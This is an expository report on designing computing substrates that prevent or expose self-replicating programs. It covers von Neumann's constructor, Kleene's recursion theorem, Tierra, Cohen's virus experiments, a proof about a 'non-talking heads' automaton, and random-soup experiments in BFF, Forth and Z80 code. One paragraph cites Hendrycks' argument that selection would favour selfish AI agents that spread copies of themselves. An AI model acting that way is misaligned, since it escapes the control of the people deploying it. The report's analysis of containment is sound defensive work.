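# Designing computing substrates that prevent or reveal self-replicating programs

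## What a self-replicating program needs, and what a designer can promise

A self-replicating program produces working copies of itself when it runs. Computer viruses and worms, which people write deliberately, are the familiar examples. Since the 1950s, researchers have also built small artificial worlds inside computers, where patterns or programs copy themselves, mutate and crowd each other out. In a few of these worlds, the first self-replicator arose without anyone writing it, as random programs ran and overwrote parts of one another.

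Whether programs replicate themselves depends heavily on the computing substrate, meaning the rules and resources under which programs run. These include the instruction set, the memory layout, the permissions to read, write and execute, and the schedule that decides what runs when. A desktop processor and its operating system form one substrate. Another is a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that all follow the same rule, which updates each cell based on its own state and its neighbours' states. A substrate's designer sets these rules before any program exists and can choose them with self-replication in mind.

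Much of the recent evidence comes from soups, populations of short programs that meet at random and run on each other's memory. In *Computational Life*, Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues (2024) usually started with a soup of 131,072 random 64-byte strings. Each string, called a tape, holds both code and data without separating them. In each epoch, or round, the simulation pairs tapes at random, joins each pair end to end, runs the result for a limited number of steps and cuts it in half again. It doesn't score or reward tapes. A tape changes only when its own or its partner's code writes to it, or when it mutates at random.

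### The copying loop

At its plainest, self-replication on a computer is a short routine:

1. Find the first byte of this program, and the first byte of some other stretch of memory.
2. Copy one byte from the first place to the second.
3. Move one byte along in both places.
4. Go back to step 2 until the whole program has gone across.
5. Get the copy to run.

The biologist Thomas Ray wrote a self-replicator almost this simple for Tierra, his simulated computer for studying evolution. The program, which Ray (1991) describes in *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life*, is 80 instructions long. It finds its two ends by searching for marker patterns, calculates its length by subtracting one address from the other, obtains a free block of that length from Tierra's operating system and copies itself there one instruction at a time. A divide instruction then gives the copy its own instruction pointer,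 the register that tracks which instruction to execute next. The first copy takes 839 executed instructions and each later one takes 813, because the parent does not measure itself again. A single parent multiplied into about 375 programs, filling the memory to Ray's 80% limit, within some 400,000 instructions.

A self-replicating program must be able to read its own code and write a copy to a place whose contents will at some point run. Something must then execute the copy.

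Substrates differ in which of these needs the program must meet itself. In Tierra, a program must issue a divide instruction before its copy can run. The soup in *Computational Life* has no such instruction and doesn't need one, because the schedule eventually runs every tape. A program there has finished replicating once it has written itself over its partner. One self-replicator that Agüera y Arcas and colleagues took from their runs is just a loop that copies one instruction per pass. Its read head moves right and its write head moves left, which reverses the copy, but the code is a palindrome, so the copy is identical to the original.

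A program also doesn't need to contain the code that copies it. In Tierra, each program has exclusive write access to its own block of memory, but any program may read or execute any part of memory (Ray 1996, *The Metaphor*). Ray soon found 45-instruction programs that had lost their copying code and ran a neighbour's instead. He called them parasites. A designer who only checked whether each program contained a complete copying routine would miss them. The designer has to check whether reading, writing and execution can come together anywhere in the substrate.

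### One description, used twice

Preventing a program from reading its own code achieves less than one might expect, though of the three needs this one looks the easiest to forbid. The reason goes back to the mathematician John von Neumann's work in the 1940s.

Von Neumann wanted to know how a machine could build another machine as complicated as itself. A machine tool is more complicated than the parts it makes. A builder seems to need a full description of its product plus the means of building it, so we would expect each generation to be simpler than the last. In the lectures included in *Theory of Self-Reproducing Automata* (1966), he solved this problem by dividing the work among three units. The notation φ(X) means a coded description of a machine X.

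- Unit A takes φ(X) and builds X from loose parts, using up the description as it goes.
- Unit B takes φ(X) and makes copies of it, without regard to its meaning.
- Unit C runs the other two in order: B makes two copies of φ(X), A spends one of them on building X, and C ties the remaining copy to X and cuts the pair loose.

Given φ(X), A + B + C therefore produces X + φ(X), for any X. If X is A + B + C itself, the machine (A + B + C) + φ(A + B + C) produces (A + B + C) + φ(A + B + C), a copy of itself as it was at the start. In this version the parent gives up its only description. If B makes three copies of the description at the first step, the parent keeps one, and the result is two complete replicators.

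The description is used twice. A interprets it as building instructions, and B copies it without interpreting it. Without the copying step, a complete description of the offspring would have to include a description of the description, and so on without end. *From Idea to Reality*, a history of early self-reproducing machines, identifies this double use as the fundamental feature of the design. Von Neumann had already described the scheme in a 1948 lecture, *The General and Logical Theory of Automata*, with building first and copying second. In that lecture he compared the description to a gene, before anyone knew the structure of DNA.

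His machine never examines itself. He considered using a tool that would search over an object, list its parts and reproduce them, but judged this harder to design because a machine's parts connect in all directions and the tool would struggle to track which ones it had already listed. A linear description is easy to copy. A rule that stops a program from reading its own running code therefore blocks the simple loop above, but a program can still replicate by carrying a description of itself as ordinary data. Programmers know a harmless relative of this trick, the quine, which is a program that prints its own source code. A quine is not a self-replicator, because nothing runs the text it prints. In *Self-replication and Computational Universality* (2025), Cotler, Hongler and Hudcová explain that a quine copies a description of the copying mechanism without producing another mechanism.

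Von Neumann's design was far too large for the computers of his time. Pesavento, in *von Neumann's Self-Reproducing Machine*, describes an implementation as a cellular automaton. The first successful run came in 1994. Agüera y Arcas, in *Is Life a Form of Computation?*, reports that it had a body of 6,329 cells and a description of 145,315 cells, and took 63 billion time steps to reproduce once. Ray's program reproduces in 813 instructions. The units differ, but most of the gap exists because Tierra provides memory allocation, instruction decoding and a way to start new programs. What Cotler and colleagues call the constructor is therefore in the substrate, and the program has little left to do except copy. In general, a self-replicator need not supply any function that the designer has built into the rules. The double use remains in Ray's program, since the same bytes are data while the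 loop copies them and instructions once they run.

### Trivial, planted and spontaneous replicators

Cotler and colleagues distinguish self-replication from superficial copying, such as red dye spreading through water until it is everywhere. Von Neumann's example was a growing crystal, which satisfies any naive definition of self-reproduction. To exclude it, he suggested also requiring that a self-reproducer can undergo mutations that its offspring inherit. His machine meets this requirement if its description includes some extra device D that plays no part in reproduction. If the description of D changes, the offspring reproduce as before but build a different device, whereas a change to the description of A, B or C, the parts that carry out reproduction, makes the next generation sterile.

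Programs can replicate as trivially as dye spreads. In 1953 Nils Aall Barricelli, a visitor at von Neumann's institute in Princeton, began computer experiments on rows of numbers. Under the simplest rules he tried, the update rule made a number n reappear n squares along at the next step. He complained that no amount of mutation would turn such numbers into anything but numbers. In Walter Fontana's later experiments with small functions that act on one another, the identity function, which returns whatever it receives, often took over the whole population, and some experimenters ban it for that reason.

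A designer should be slow to dismiss these cases. A population of identity functions is an evolutionary dead end, so a designer concerned only with evolution can ignore it, but it can still fill the memory and displace useful work. The stricter definitions also make it doubtful that Tierra's programs and the replicators of random soups qualify, since on Cotler and colleagues' account they mainly copy a description and leave the construction to the host system. This report counts them as self-replicators because they still multiply, and some of them evolve.

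Tests also differ in where the first self-replicator comes from. Ray put a hand-written one into an otherwise empty memory and watched its descendants, while Agüera y Arcas and colleagues started from random bytes and waited for one to arise. A substrate can support self-replicators in one of these tests but not the other. In SUBLEQ, a language with a single instruction, people can write working self-replicators by hand, but none arose from random code in the 2024 runs. The reverse happened in Coreworld, an older system in which many programs share one memory. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues recount that self-replicators of just two instructions often took over there, while a more elaborate one that the experimenters planted failed to spread and eventually died out because of its own copying errors.

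### Why anyone would want a guarantee

Ray first planned to release his programs into the memory of a real machine. According to Levy (1992), in *Artificial life*, he meant to use an isolated personal computer labelled "containment facility", with metal bars over the disk drive and the serial port. This was late in 1989, about a year after the Internet Worm had spread across computer networks. Unlike the worm, Ray's programs would have evolved, and selection would have favoured whichever were hardest to remove. Chris Langton and Doyne Farmer, researchers at Los Alamos, advised him to simulate an imaginary computer instead, with a machine language that no real processor could execute.

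Ray took the advice, and his 1991 paper lists this danger as the most urgent reason for working on a virtual machine. In *Containment* (1995), he wrote that outside Tierra the organisms are "nothing but data". In terms of the three needs, the bytes may travel, but nothing will execute them where they arrive. The argument holds as long as the simulator has no flaw that lets data run as real code. When Ray proposed a version of Tierra spanning many networked computers, Sun Microsystems hired an outside security expert, Tsutomu Shimomura, to review it.

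Computer viruses are a familiar reason to design computing substrates that prevent or reveal self-replicating programs. A virus inserts a copy of itself into other programs, and the copy runs when someone runs those programs.

A more speculative reason concerns AI. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argues that natural selection operates on any systems that compete and vary, and that among AI agents it would favour selfish ones. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) uses the same argument and adds that selection influences which AIs spread most widely. But much of that spread would come from companies choosing which systems to deploy, and a substrate's design can affect only the copying that programs do themselves.

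### Five guarantees

These worries call for promises of different strength. A designer might offer any of five, from the boldest to the most modest.

1. None can exist. No program replicates in this substrate, however cleverly somebody writes it. The claim covers every possible program, so only a proof can support it. Cotler and colleagues have such a proof for one cellular automaton, which can nonetheless carry out any computation that a Turing machine can.
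2. None is likely to appear. Self-replicators are possible, but random code will rarely turn into one, given a soup of a stated size and a stated running time. The evidence is a count of runs, and silence in a thousand runs does not settle what a million would show.
3. None spreads. A self-replicator may arise or arrive from outside, but its copies never take over. The natural test is to plant one, preferably a good one.
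4. None evolves. Copies may multiply, but they do not pass on changes that selection could work with. Ray thought that the viruses and worms of his day were like this, able to replicate but "fortunately" not to evolve, because a random change to ordinary machine code almost always breaks it.
5. None goes unseen. Self-replicators may do all of the above, and somebody will notice in time to act.

The promises on this list cannot all be ranked by strength. A proof that no self-replicator can exist delivers the other four, but a low chance that one appears spontaneously does not protect against a person introducing one, and a substrate that resists planted replicators may still repeatedly produce weak ones. Ray accepted that self-replicators would appear, spread and evolve inside Tierra, but he wanted none of his programs to be able to replicate on the machine outside it. That is the strongest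 promise on the list, applied to a different substrate.

That difference in level also limits the strongest promise a designer could make, that no self-replicator can exist. Tierra is itself a program on an ordinary computer, and any substrate capable of universal computation can simulate it, given enough memory and time. Ray's 80-instruction program would then copy itself inside the simulation, even if the substrate's own rules forbid self-replication. A proof of that claim must therefore define what counts as a self-replicator, and at which level.

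## Proving that a computer cannot host replicators

It seems impossible to prove that a useful substrate cannot host self-replicators. A general-purpose computer can carry out any computation, and copying a program is a very simple one, so it seems that every general-purpose computer can host self-replicators. A theorem supports this guess.

### Programs that print themselves

The logician Stephen Kleene published his second recursion theorem in 1938. In Gladychev's version (*Computer Viruses*, 2020), for any computable function f of two inputs there is a program e whose result on every input x is f(e, x). So whatever a computation can do to a program's text, some program does to its own text, without needing a special instruction to read it.

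If f simply returns its first input, then e prints itself and is a quine. The obvious way to write one, storing the program's whole text inside the program, runs into the endless regress that von Neumann's copying step avoids. Gladychev gets around this in three moves:

1. The program stores its own text, leaving out the one line that does the storing.
2. It rebuilds the missing line, which is a "store" command followed by the text it has just stored.
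3. It prints the stored text with the rebuilt line back in place.

The stored text is used twice, much as the description is in von Neumann's machine. *A Swiss Pocket Knife for Computability* (2013) is one of several works that state Kleene's theorem for a whole class of languages, in this case "any acceptable programming language", which includes every ordinary general-purpose one. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) treats both quines and von Neumann's machine as direct consequences of the theorem.

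Kleene's recursion theorem does not by itself prove that a computer can host replicators. Gladychev derives a virus from it, but his derivation also depends on how he models the computer. He models a computer as a list of data files and program files, and a program as a function that takes the whole list and returns a changed one. He then picks a function f that replaces every program file with f's first input. By Kleene's theorem, there is a program e that overwrites every program on the computer with e. This result relies on the model's assumptions that a program's output becomes the new contents of the machine and that anything in the program list can run. If the output went to a screen instead, the same theorem would yield a program that fills the screen with its own text.

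A self-replicator must read its own code, write a copy, and get the copy to run. Kleene's recursion theorem guarantees only the first of these, so a designer can't prevent programs in a general-purpose language from reading their own code. Whether they can write and run copies still depends on the substrate.

### Two ways to be universal

Cotler and colleagues prove that this gap exists in cellular automata. They begin by distinguishing two meanings of "universal computer."

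A Turing machine is an idealised computer. Its head moves along an unlimited row of cells, reading and writing one symbol at a time according to a fixed table of rules. The row is also called a tape, but it is unrelated to the 64-byte tapes of a soup. A universal Turing machine can run any other Turing machine, given its description.

A cellular automaton is locally universal if a finite patch of its cells can behave as a universal Turing machine, with the patch growing only as the machine uses more memory. The machine's contents must be translated into a pattern of cells, and the result must be translated back. Cotler and colleagues limit how much computing time this translation may take, because otherwise it could do all the computing instead of the automaton. Rule 110, a one-dimensional automaton with two states per cell, meets this definition. They traced its simulation of a Turing machine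 through two intermediate systems and showed that the whole translation takes only polynomial time, meaning that the time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's size.

Global universality is a much stronger property. A globally universal automaton can reproduce the entire history of any other automaton of the same or lower dimension, over the whole infinite grid, using a block of its own cells for each simulated cell. The simulation preserves the parallelism of the original. Conway's Game of Life, a two-state automaton on a square grid, is universal in both senses.

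An automaton can host a universal Turing machine without being able to simulate every other automaton. Some reversible automata, whose steps can all be run backwards, can host a universal Turing machine, but no reversible automaton can globally simulate one that loses information as it runs.

### A test that every real replicator passes

Nobody has a complete definition of non-trivial self-replication, and Cotler and colleagues leave that problem open. But we can still prove that a substrate has no self-replicators by showing that nothing in it meets a mild condition that every genuine self-replicator would meet. The proof then holds under any stricter definition.

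Their condition concerns a bounded region of cells that runs through a sequence of T different patterns, one per time step, where T is at least 2. Any other region that runs through the same sequence counts as a copy, even if it is shifted, rotated or reflected, or starts at a different point in the sequence. The automaton meets the condition if, from some starting configuration, the number of copies grows without bound.

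Two conditions keep this criterion from being too easy to meet. First, T is at least 2, so the copies must change over time. A black cell that spreads across a white grid would satisfy Edward Moore's older criterion, which only counts patterns, but it fails this one because the black cells never change. Second, the starting configuration must be repetitive outside some finite area, and the number of copies must be finite each time they are counted. Otherwise, a starting grid that already contained infinitely many copies, or a schedule for producing them, could qualify as replication.

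The condition does not track which copy descends from which, and it allows individual copies to die. Von Neumann's machine meets the condition. So does Langton's loop, an 86-cell pattern that builds more loops beside itself, and so does Byl's 12-cell simplification of that loop, which takes 25 steps to make a copy.

*Copying versus self-construction in cellular automata* (Doubrovinski, 2026) analyses a rule that shows how mild a condition proliferation is. In the rule's simplest form, a cell on a square grid turns black if an odd number of its four neighbours are black, and white otherwise. This rule copies every drawing, so that one six cells across becomes four after 8 steps and sixteen after 72. Doubrovinski concludes that proliferation alone is a poor test of self-reproduction, since the rule does the copying whatever the drawing. He would count an object as a self-reproducer only if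 it contains a code and a machine, changes to the code pass to the offspring while changes to the machine do not, and the copying stops when the machine is removed.

These drawings do appear to pass Cotler and colleagues' test, because a drawing and whatever the rule turns it into one step later form a sequence of length two, and each copy repeats that sequence. This counts against the test as a definition of life, but it is an advantage for a designer. A designer who relied on Doubrovinski's definition could approve his parity rule, under which every piece of data multiplies. If nothing in a substrate passes Cotler and colleagues' less strict test, the substrate is also free of that kind of copying, except for copies that never change.

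### Heads that cannot meet

The automaton that Cotler and colleagues built is a single row of cells. Each cell holds a symbol, an arrow or no arrow, and either a head or no head. Every head follows the table of a universal Turing machine, with three additions:

- Heads that end up next to each other halt permanently.
- A head that leaves a cell marks it with an arrow pointing the way it went.
- A head halts instead of entering a cell whose arrow points in the direction the head is moving.

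The arrows work because a head's own trail always points towards it. A head retraces its path by moving against the arrows, which the rules allow. An arrow that points the same way as the head is moving must come from another head or from the starting configuration. Each head therefore marks out a territory that no other head can enter, even when the first head is elsewhere in that territory. Cotler and colleagues call this the "non-talking heads" automaton.

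The automaton is still a general-purpose computer, because a single head on an unmarked row never meets another head or a foreign arrow and so runs as an ordinary universal Turing machine. The arrows multiply the number of possible cell states by four. An implementation should follow this description rather than the paper's formula, because the formula's final catch-all case, read literally, would place a new halted head beside an ordinary moving one.

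Cotler and colleagues use these rules to prove that a head always stays strictly between the starting positions of its two neighbours, a result they call the trapping lemma. For example, suppose heads A, B and C start at cells 0, 10 and 20 on an otherwise unmarked row. B waits while A moves, then travels left as far as it can.

| What A does first | Arrows that A leaves | Where B stops | Why |
|---|---|---|---|
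| Walks right to cell 6 | → on cells 0 to 5 | Cell 7 | B is next to A |
| Walks right to 6, then back to 3 | → on cells 0 to 3, ← on cells 4 to 6 | Cell 7 | The arrow on cell 6 points left |
| Walks left to cell −4 | ← on cells 0 to −3 | Cell 1 | The arrow on cell 0 points left |

B never reaches cell 0. If A is still at its starting cell, B runs into it. If A has moved left, the left-pointing arrow it put on cell 0 stops B. If A has moved right, B meets A or one of A's arrows before reaching cell 0. The same reasoning applies on the other side, so B always stays within cells 1 to 19.

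### Why the copies run out

A and C each have a neighbour on only one side. C can travel right forever, printing the same sentence a million times. This does not count as replication under the condition, because the sentences never change after C writes them. A region can change only if a head is in it at some point, and no rule of this automaton creates heads.

Over the T steps of a pattern, one head can occupy at most T different cells, so it can cause changes in at most T separate regions. The three heads in the example can therefore sustain at most 3T copies at once. For a pattern that lasts two steps, the limit is six, however long the automaton runs.

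The published proof handles a harder case, in which the row already contains infinitely many heads in a repeating arrangement. A self-replicator might then spread by taking over existing heads, but the trapping lemma rules this out. Cotler and colleagues divide the background into blocks whose heads never leave them. Activity in the finite area in the middle can disturb only the nearest block on each side, so all the new copies must fit into a fixed stretch of cells, which can hold only a limited number. If blocks further out also contain copies of a pattern, the repeating background contains infinitely many of them, so the pattern does not meet the requirement of a finite count.

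The automaton relies on two separate features. Heads never create heads, and no head can change what another head does. If a designer keeps only the first feature, a program could spread by taking over idle processors already in the soup. Cotler and colleagues compare their automaton to a cell that can read its genes and build proteins from them but cannot reproduce.

The proof depends on the rules holding exactly. A fault that erased an arrow or created a stray head would undermine the lemma. Cotler and colleagues leave the effect of noise to future work.

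### What the guarantee costs

A designer can't guarantee that a globally universal automaton is free of self-replicators, because it can simulate von Neumann's automaton block by block, with all the simulated activity going on in parallel. A self-replicator in von Neumann's automaton becomes a larger, slower one in the automaton simulating it. Cotler and colleagues assert this instead of deriving it, because they have no full definition of self-replication. They call it "natural to require" that an automaton count as self-replicating if it can globally simulate one that is. It's hard to see how a reasonable definition could break this rule.

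Every globally universal automaton can host universal self-replicators, which are self-replicators that can also carry out any computation. Every automaton that can host those is locally universal. Neither converse holds. The non-talking heads are locally universal but host no self-replicators. No reversible automaton can be globally universal, yet some three-dimensional reversible automaton can simulate von Neumann's and so host his machine. An automaton that provably excludes self-replicators therefore cannot be globally universal, but that alone does not exclude them.

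It is unknown whether many substrates can host replicators. Cotler and colleagues conjecture that Rule 110 can host universal self-replicators, but nobody has found one. No general procedure can settle such questions, because whether a given automaton is globally universal is undecidable. A designer who wants a proof will therefore probably have to build an obstacle to replication into the rules from the start, as Cotler and colleagues did, since they may never find a proof for a finished substrate.

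Simulating a substrate without finding replicators does not prove that it cannot host them. In *The Self-Replication Phase Diagram*, Yin (2026) tested all 262,144 two-state rules of the Game of Life's type and found multiplying patterns in 20,152 of them, or 7.69%. The other rules showed none in 256 steps from two random starting densities on a 64 by 64 grid. Yin's smaller census, of 1,024 rules in which a cell responds to only four neighbours, shows how weak such negative results are. The same short test found multiplying patterns in 49 of these rules, but a test with four starting grids per density and 512 steps found them in 340. Yin suspects that most of the extra cases are real ones that the short test missed, although a multiplying pattern on a small grid does not prove unlimited replication either.

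### A soup on one head's tape

The theorem does not rule out self-replicators one level up, as Tierra's programs are one level above the computer that runs them. A single head with plenty of unmarked cells can be programmed to simulate a soup. A soup of the size that Agüera y Arcas and colleagues typically used is about 8.4 million bytes. If the alphabet has a symbol for each possible byte, the soup fits into that many cells, plus some for the simulating program. The trapping lemma does not prevent this, because neighbouring heads could start 20 million cells apart. If random code turns into self-replicators when a laptop runs the soup, it will do so here too, because the head carries out the same computation.

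Cotler and colleagues don't raise this objection. It is an inference from the local universality that they prove, and it doesn't contradict their theorem. The simulated self-replicators fail the condition because a single head does all the computing. It changes only a handful of cells at any moment, while the other copies stay unchanged on the tape, like the sentences that C printed. One pass over the soup takes at least 8.4 million steps, so that many steps may separate two of a copy's own instructions.

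Cotler and colleagues come closest to this point in their discussion of open problems, where they consider a known method by which a reversible one-dimensional automaton can simulate any other one-dimensional automaton. Each simulated step takes longer as the number of occupied cells grows. Simulated self-replicators would thus slow down as they multiplied, and the copies would share no fixed sequence of patterns over time. Cotler and colleagues conclude that this kind of simulation cannot show that the reversible automaton meets their condition.

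How much the objection matters depends on what the guarantee was for. The simulated population can't spread past its head's territory or use a second head, so the rest of the substrate is safe from it. Inside that territory the theorem offers no protection, and the simulated programs can multiply, evolve and overwrite useful data that the head keeps within their reach. If people use the substrate by running programs in an interpreter, they need protection at the interpreter's level, and the interpreter's own rules have to provide it.

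Cohen (1987), in *Computer Viruses*, noted that a processor's microcode, the built-in layer that carries out machine instructions, may be fixed and impossible to infect, but programs in the machine language it interprets can still be infected. The same is true of programs in LISP, APL and Basic, since anyone can write a virus in those languages.

### Sharing, passing on and interpreting

Cohen studied computers on which many people worked at once, and asked what allows a virus to spread between them. He found three properties.

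If a system has three properties, a virus can spread to every user its starting point can reach through any chain of sharing. The first is sharing, which means that information can travel from one user to another. The second is transitivity, which means that if A can pass information to B, and B can pass it to C, then A's information can reach C, whether or not B realises it. The third is general interpretation, which lets users treat any information they receive as a program.

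He backed this up with experiments on a Unix system in 1983. He hid a virus in a new program for displaying file structures and announced the program on the system's bulletin board. In each of five attacks he obtained all system rights in under an hour, and once in under five minutes. He carried out every infection by hand to keep it under control. He deliberately avoided exploiting bugs in the system, so the attacks depended only on users running each other's programs, which the system allowed.

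Protection then means removing or limiting at least one of the properties. Each option has its cost:

- **No sharing.** Cohen calls this isolationism. A virus can't leave the partition where it starts, but nobody benefits from anyone else's work. It amounts to giving each partition its own computer.
- **Limited passing on.** A system could count how many times information has changed hands and refuse to use it past some limit. If a file that has changed hands eight times enters a process with a count of two, the count for the process rises to nine. Exact tracking of information flow is an NP-complete problem, which in practice means it takes far too long on large systems. Real systems have to overestimate, and they gradually forbid more and more sharing.
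- **Limited interpretation.** If no program can change and no information can affect a decision, infection is impossible. A system that can only display files is safe in this way, but nobody could develop software on it.

In these terms, the non-talking heads automaton is a form of isolationism that comes with a proof. Each head is a general-purpose computer, and the rules prevent only sharing between heads. The simulated soup also fits this analysis, because everything within one head's territory is shared, just as Cohen's partitions do not protect the programs inside them from each other.

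Cohen was concerned with viruses that people write, and he dismissed the idea that one might arise by chance, comparing it to monkeys at keyboards. That was reasonable for the computers he had in mind, but random soups have since produced self-replicators in ordinary laboratory runs. His three properties describe how a copy can spread, but they don't indicate how likely the first copy is to appear.

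Cohen also left open whether a machine could allow enough operations to be useful and still make infection impossible, even when everyone shares everything. Such a machine would fall somewhere between one that only displays files and one that can run anything. The question matters to anyone for whom isolation is impractical. The non-talking heads do not answer it, since they have unrestricted operations and no sharing.

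## Finding the features that let replicators take over random code

A designer with no proof about a substrate can still learn from experiments. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues ran random bytes as programs in several languages, and replicators took over in most but not all of them. Comparing the two groups may show which features replicators need, though the experiments varied many things at once, which weakens the comparison.

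### A language with ten instructions

Most of the runs used BFF, an extension of Brainfuck, a deliberately awkward language that Urban Müller released in 1993. Brainfuck has eight commands, and its only arithmetic is adding or subtracting one. It keeps code separate from data, reads from an input stream and writes to an output stream. BFF puts code and data on the same tape and replaces input and output with instructions that copy a byte between the positions of two pointers, called heads. Both heads and the instruction pointer start at the first byte.

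| Instruction | Effect |
|---|---|
| `<` and `>` | Move the first head one byte left or right |
| `{` and `}` | Move the second head one byte left or right |
| `+` and `-` | Add one to, or subtract one from, the byte under the first head |
| `.` | Copy the byte under the first head to the second head's position |
| `,` | Copy the byte under the second head to the first head's position |
| `[` | If the byte under the first head is zero, jump forward to the matching `]` |
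| `]` | If the byte under the first head is not zero, jump back to the matching `[` |

Of the 256 possible byte values, ten are BFF instructions, and zero ends loops. The others do nothing when executed, though they can serve as data. A random 64-byte tape therefore holds an average of 2.5 instructions, too few for most tapes to do anything interesting.

A joined pair of tapes is 128 bytes long, and the simulation executes it from the first byte until it has read 8,192 characters or reached an unmatched bracket. The rules don't mark the border between the tapes, so an instruction can write to byte 70, in the second program, just as it can write to byte 7, in the first. The first tape's code runs first and may destroy the second tape's code before any of it executes.

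### One replicator, step by step

The palindromic replicator that Agüera y Arcas and colleagues took from their runs needs very little code. They gathered its working characters together and blanked out the rest. Sixteen characters remained, eight at the start of the tape and the same eight in reverse order at the end. A loop of five instructions does the copying. With the joined bytes numbered from 0 to 127, its first pass goes like this:

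| Instruction | What happens | First head | Second head |
|---|---|---|---|
| `[` | Byte 0 is not zero, so the loop begins | 0 | 0 |
| `{` | The second head steps left from the start and comes round to the far end | 0 | 127 |
| `.` | Byte 0 goes to position 127 | 0 | 127 |
| `>` | The first head moves on | 1 | 127 |
| `]` | Byte 1 is not zero, so execution jumps back | 1 | 127 |

The second pass copies byte 1 to position 126, and the 64th copies byte 63 to position 64. At that point the replicator has replaced all of its partner's code. The tape contains no zeros, so the loop continues until the step limit, but it only overwrites bytes with identical ones.

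The instruction pointer never leaves the loop, so the partner's code never runs and the replicator works with any partner. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues write this as a chemical reaction, S + F → 2S, in which the replicator S uses up the "food" F.

Several features of BFF let the loop be this short. One instruction copies a byte unchanged. The heads always start in the same place, so the program doesn't have to find its own beginning, and a single step to the left wraps around into the partner's memory. If the second head stopped at the edge of the tape instead, this loop would copy nothing into its partner.

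The first replicator in a soup does not always take over. In one run the team followed closely, a replicator arose around epoch 2,355, after one tape had copied characters into another. Zeros disrupted its copying, because a zero under the first head ends a loop like the one above and leaves the copy unfinished. Zeros then became common in the soup for a while, until a new family of replicators that could handle them took over. Fischbacher (2025), in *Life at the Boundary of Chemical Kinetics and Program Execution*, compares the episode to a disease followed by a form of immunity.

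### How often replicators took over

The team ran each version of the experiment 1,000 times, judging takeover by how compressible the soup had become.

| Version | Epochs | Runs with a takeover |
|---|---|---|
| Mutation rate of 0.024%, random pairings | 16,000 | 40% |
| No mutation, random pairings | 16,000 | About 40% |
| No mutation, pairings from a fixed sequence | 16,000 | About 50% |
| Mutation rate of 0.024%, random pairings | 128 | 0.3% (3 runs) |

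The short runs test whether the random starting bytes already contained replicators. If they did, 128 epochs would usually have been long enough for the replicators to spread, and takeovers would have been little more common in the long runs. The test can miss some replicators because a lone one often dies before it spreads. When the team planted one, it took over in only 22% of runs. But even if the short runs missed four in five, only about 14 soups in 1,000 would have started with a replicator, far fewer than the 400 that replicators eventually took over.

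The short runs also show that a brief test can miss takeovers. If the chance of a takeover stays at 3 in 1,000 for every 128 epochs, it adds up to about 31% over 16,000 epochs (125 such stretches). Three cases are too few for a precise rate, but the result is not far from the observed 40%. A designer who watched a few hundred soups for 128 epochs each could easily see no takeovers and approve a substrate in which replicators take over two soups in five within 16,000 epochs.

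Raising the mutation rate made takeovers come sooner, but removing mutation did not prevent them. In the runs with fixed pairings, no new randomness entered the soup after the starting bytes were set, so everything that followed depended on what the programs did to each other. These runs had more takeovers. With 1,000 runs, the sampling error on the percentage of runs with takeovers is under two points, so chance is unlikely to explain the gap. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues call the result a surprise and don't explain it. Designers therefore can't rely on error-free memory to prevent takeovers if programs can rewrite each other.

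The team concluded that replicators arise mostly because code modifies itself and its neighbours. Knierim, Versari and colleagues (2026) dispute this explanation for the first replicator. In *BFF*, a paper from the same group, they report that random mutation alone finds BFF replicators at least as easily, although they agree that a takeover requires programs to interact.

### Who can reach whom

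In the standard soup, any tape can meet any other. The team also placed 32,400 BFF tapes on a grid of 240 by 135 and let each interact only with tapes up to two cells away in each direction. Replicators still emerged, but they spread more slowly. In a fully mixed soup of that size, a replicator that doubled every epoch could fill the soup in about 15 epochs. On the grid, copies advance at most two cells per epoch, so even a replicator that starts in the centre needs at least 60 epochs to reach the far edges. Local interaction therefore delays a takeover and lets different replicators coexist and compete in different areas.

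Another layout replaces the separate programs with a single long tape, usually of 65,536 bytes. The simulation repeatedly picks a random position and executes from there until it reaches an error or a step limit. BFF replicators also arose in this layout, but their type depended on where the heads started. When both heads started at the instruction pointer, trivial copiers with no loop quickly took over. Looping replicators arose when the second head started some distance away. The team had the impression that this gap had to be somewhat more than 8 bytes, such as 12 or 16.

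### Forth, two real processors and SUBLEQ

Forth is a family of languages built around a stack, a pile of values from which instructions normally take the most recent. In the team's Forth soup, half of the 256 byte values are jumps and a quarter are instructions that put a number on the stack. One of the remaining instructions, 0C in hexadecimal, copies a byte to the corresponding place on the partner's tape, 64 bytes further on. If the stack is empty, it copies the first byte of its own tape. A tape that starts with 0C therefore writes 0C at the start of its partner, so that single byte is a self-replicator. About 512 of 131,072 random tapes would start with it.

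Replicators that copy whole tapes soon built on this one-byte copier. Nearly all of 1,000 runs had a takeover within 1,000 epochs, whereas only 40% of BFF runs did within 16,000 epochs.

The team adapted the same instruction set to a long tape in two ways, measuring the 64-byte offset either from the instruction pointer or from the nearest preceding multiple of 64. Neither version produced replicators. When the team planted a hand-written replicator, it filled the whole tape and persisted, so the substrate could support replicators even though none arose spontaneously.

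A third long-tape version, with a different instruction set, did produce replicators. Poor ones appeared within seconds. They were strings of push and copy instructions without a loop, and they filled their surroundings with more such strings until mutations broke them. Good replicators appeared after about a minute, or 180 billion instructions. The simulation made one random mutation per 400,000 instructions, so by then it had changed each byte of the tape about seven times on average.

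A typical good replicator had a long idle stretch followed by seven working instructions. Execution started at random positions, and starting in the middle of the working code usually caused an error, so the idle stretch provided a safe place to start. The replicator's loop copied the next replicator's idle stretch instead of its own.

The team also ran an emulator of the Zilog Z80, a real 8-bit processor. They filled a grid with random 16-byte programs, repeatedly joined two neighbours in random order and ran the result for 256 steps. Any address beyond the 32 joined bytes wrapped round to a valid one. This kept programs from reaching memory outside the pair, but it also meant every write landed inside it.

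The first Z80 replicators copied themselves using the stack. The emulator starts the stack at the end of memory, and each push instruction writes two bytes to it, so the first program can write into the second without working out an address. Replicators using the Z80's block-copy instructions, which move a whole run of bytes at once, usually displaced the stack-based ones later. *Coevolution of self-replication and function in a digital primordial soup* (Cicala, Niklasson et al., 2026) reports the same order in a larger Z80 population.

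On the Intel 8080, which the team tried only in the long-tape layout, the replicators always seemed to be two repeated bytes, such as 01 C5. The byte 01 loads the next two bytes into a pair of registers, and C5 pushes that pair onto the stack, which writes the pattern somewhere new. If execution starts on C5 instead, the program first writes two zeros, which do nothing when executed. These replicators fill the memory without a loop. The paper adds that copiers without a loop cannot fill a long BFF tape, which conflicts with its earlier report unless the claim covers only the version with separated heads.

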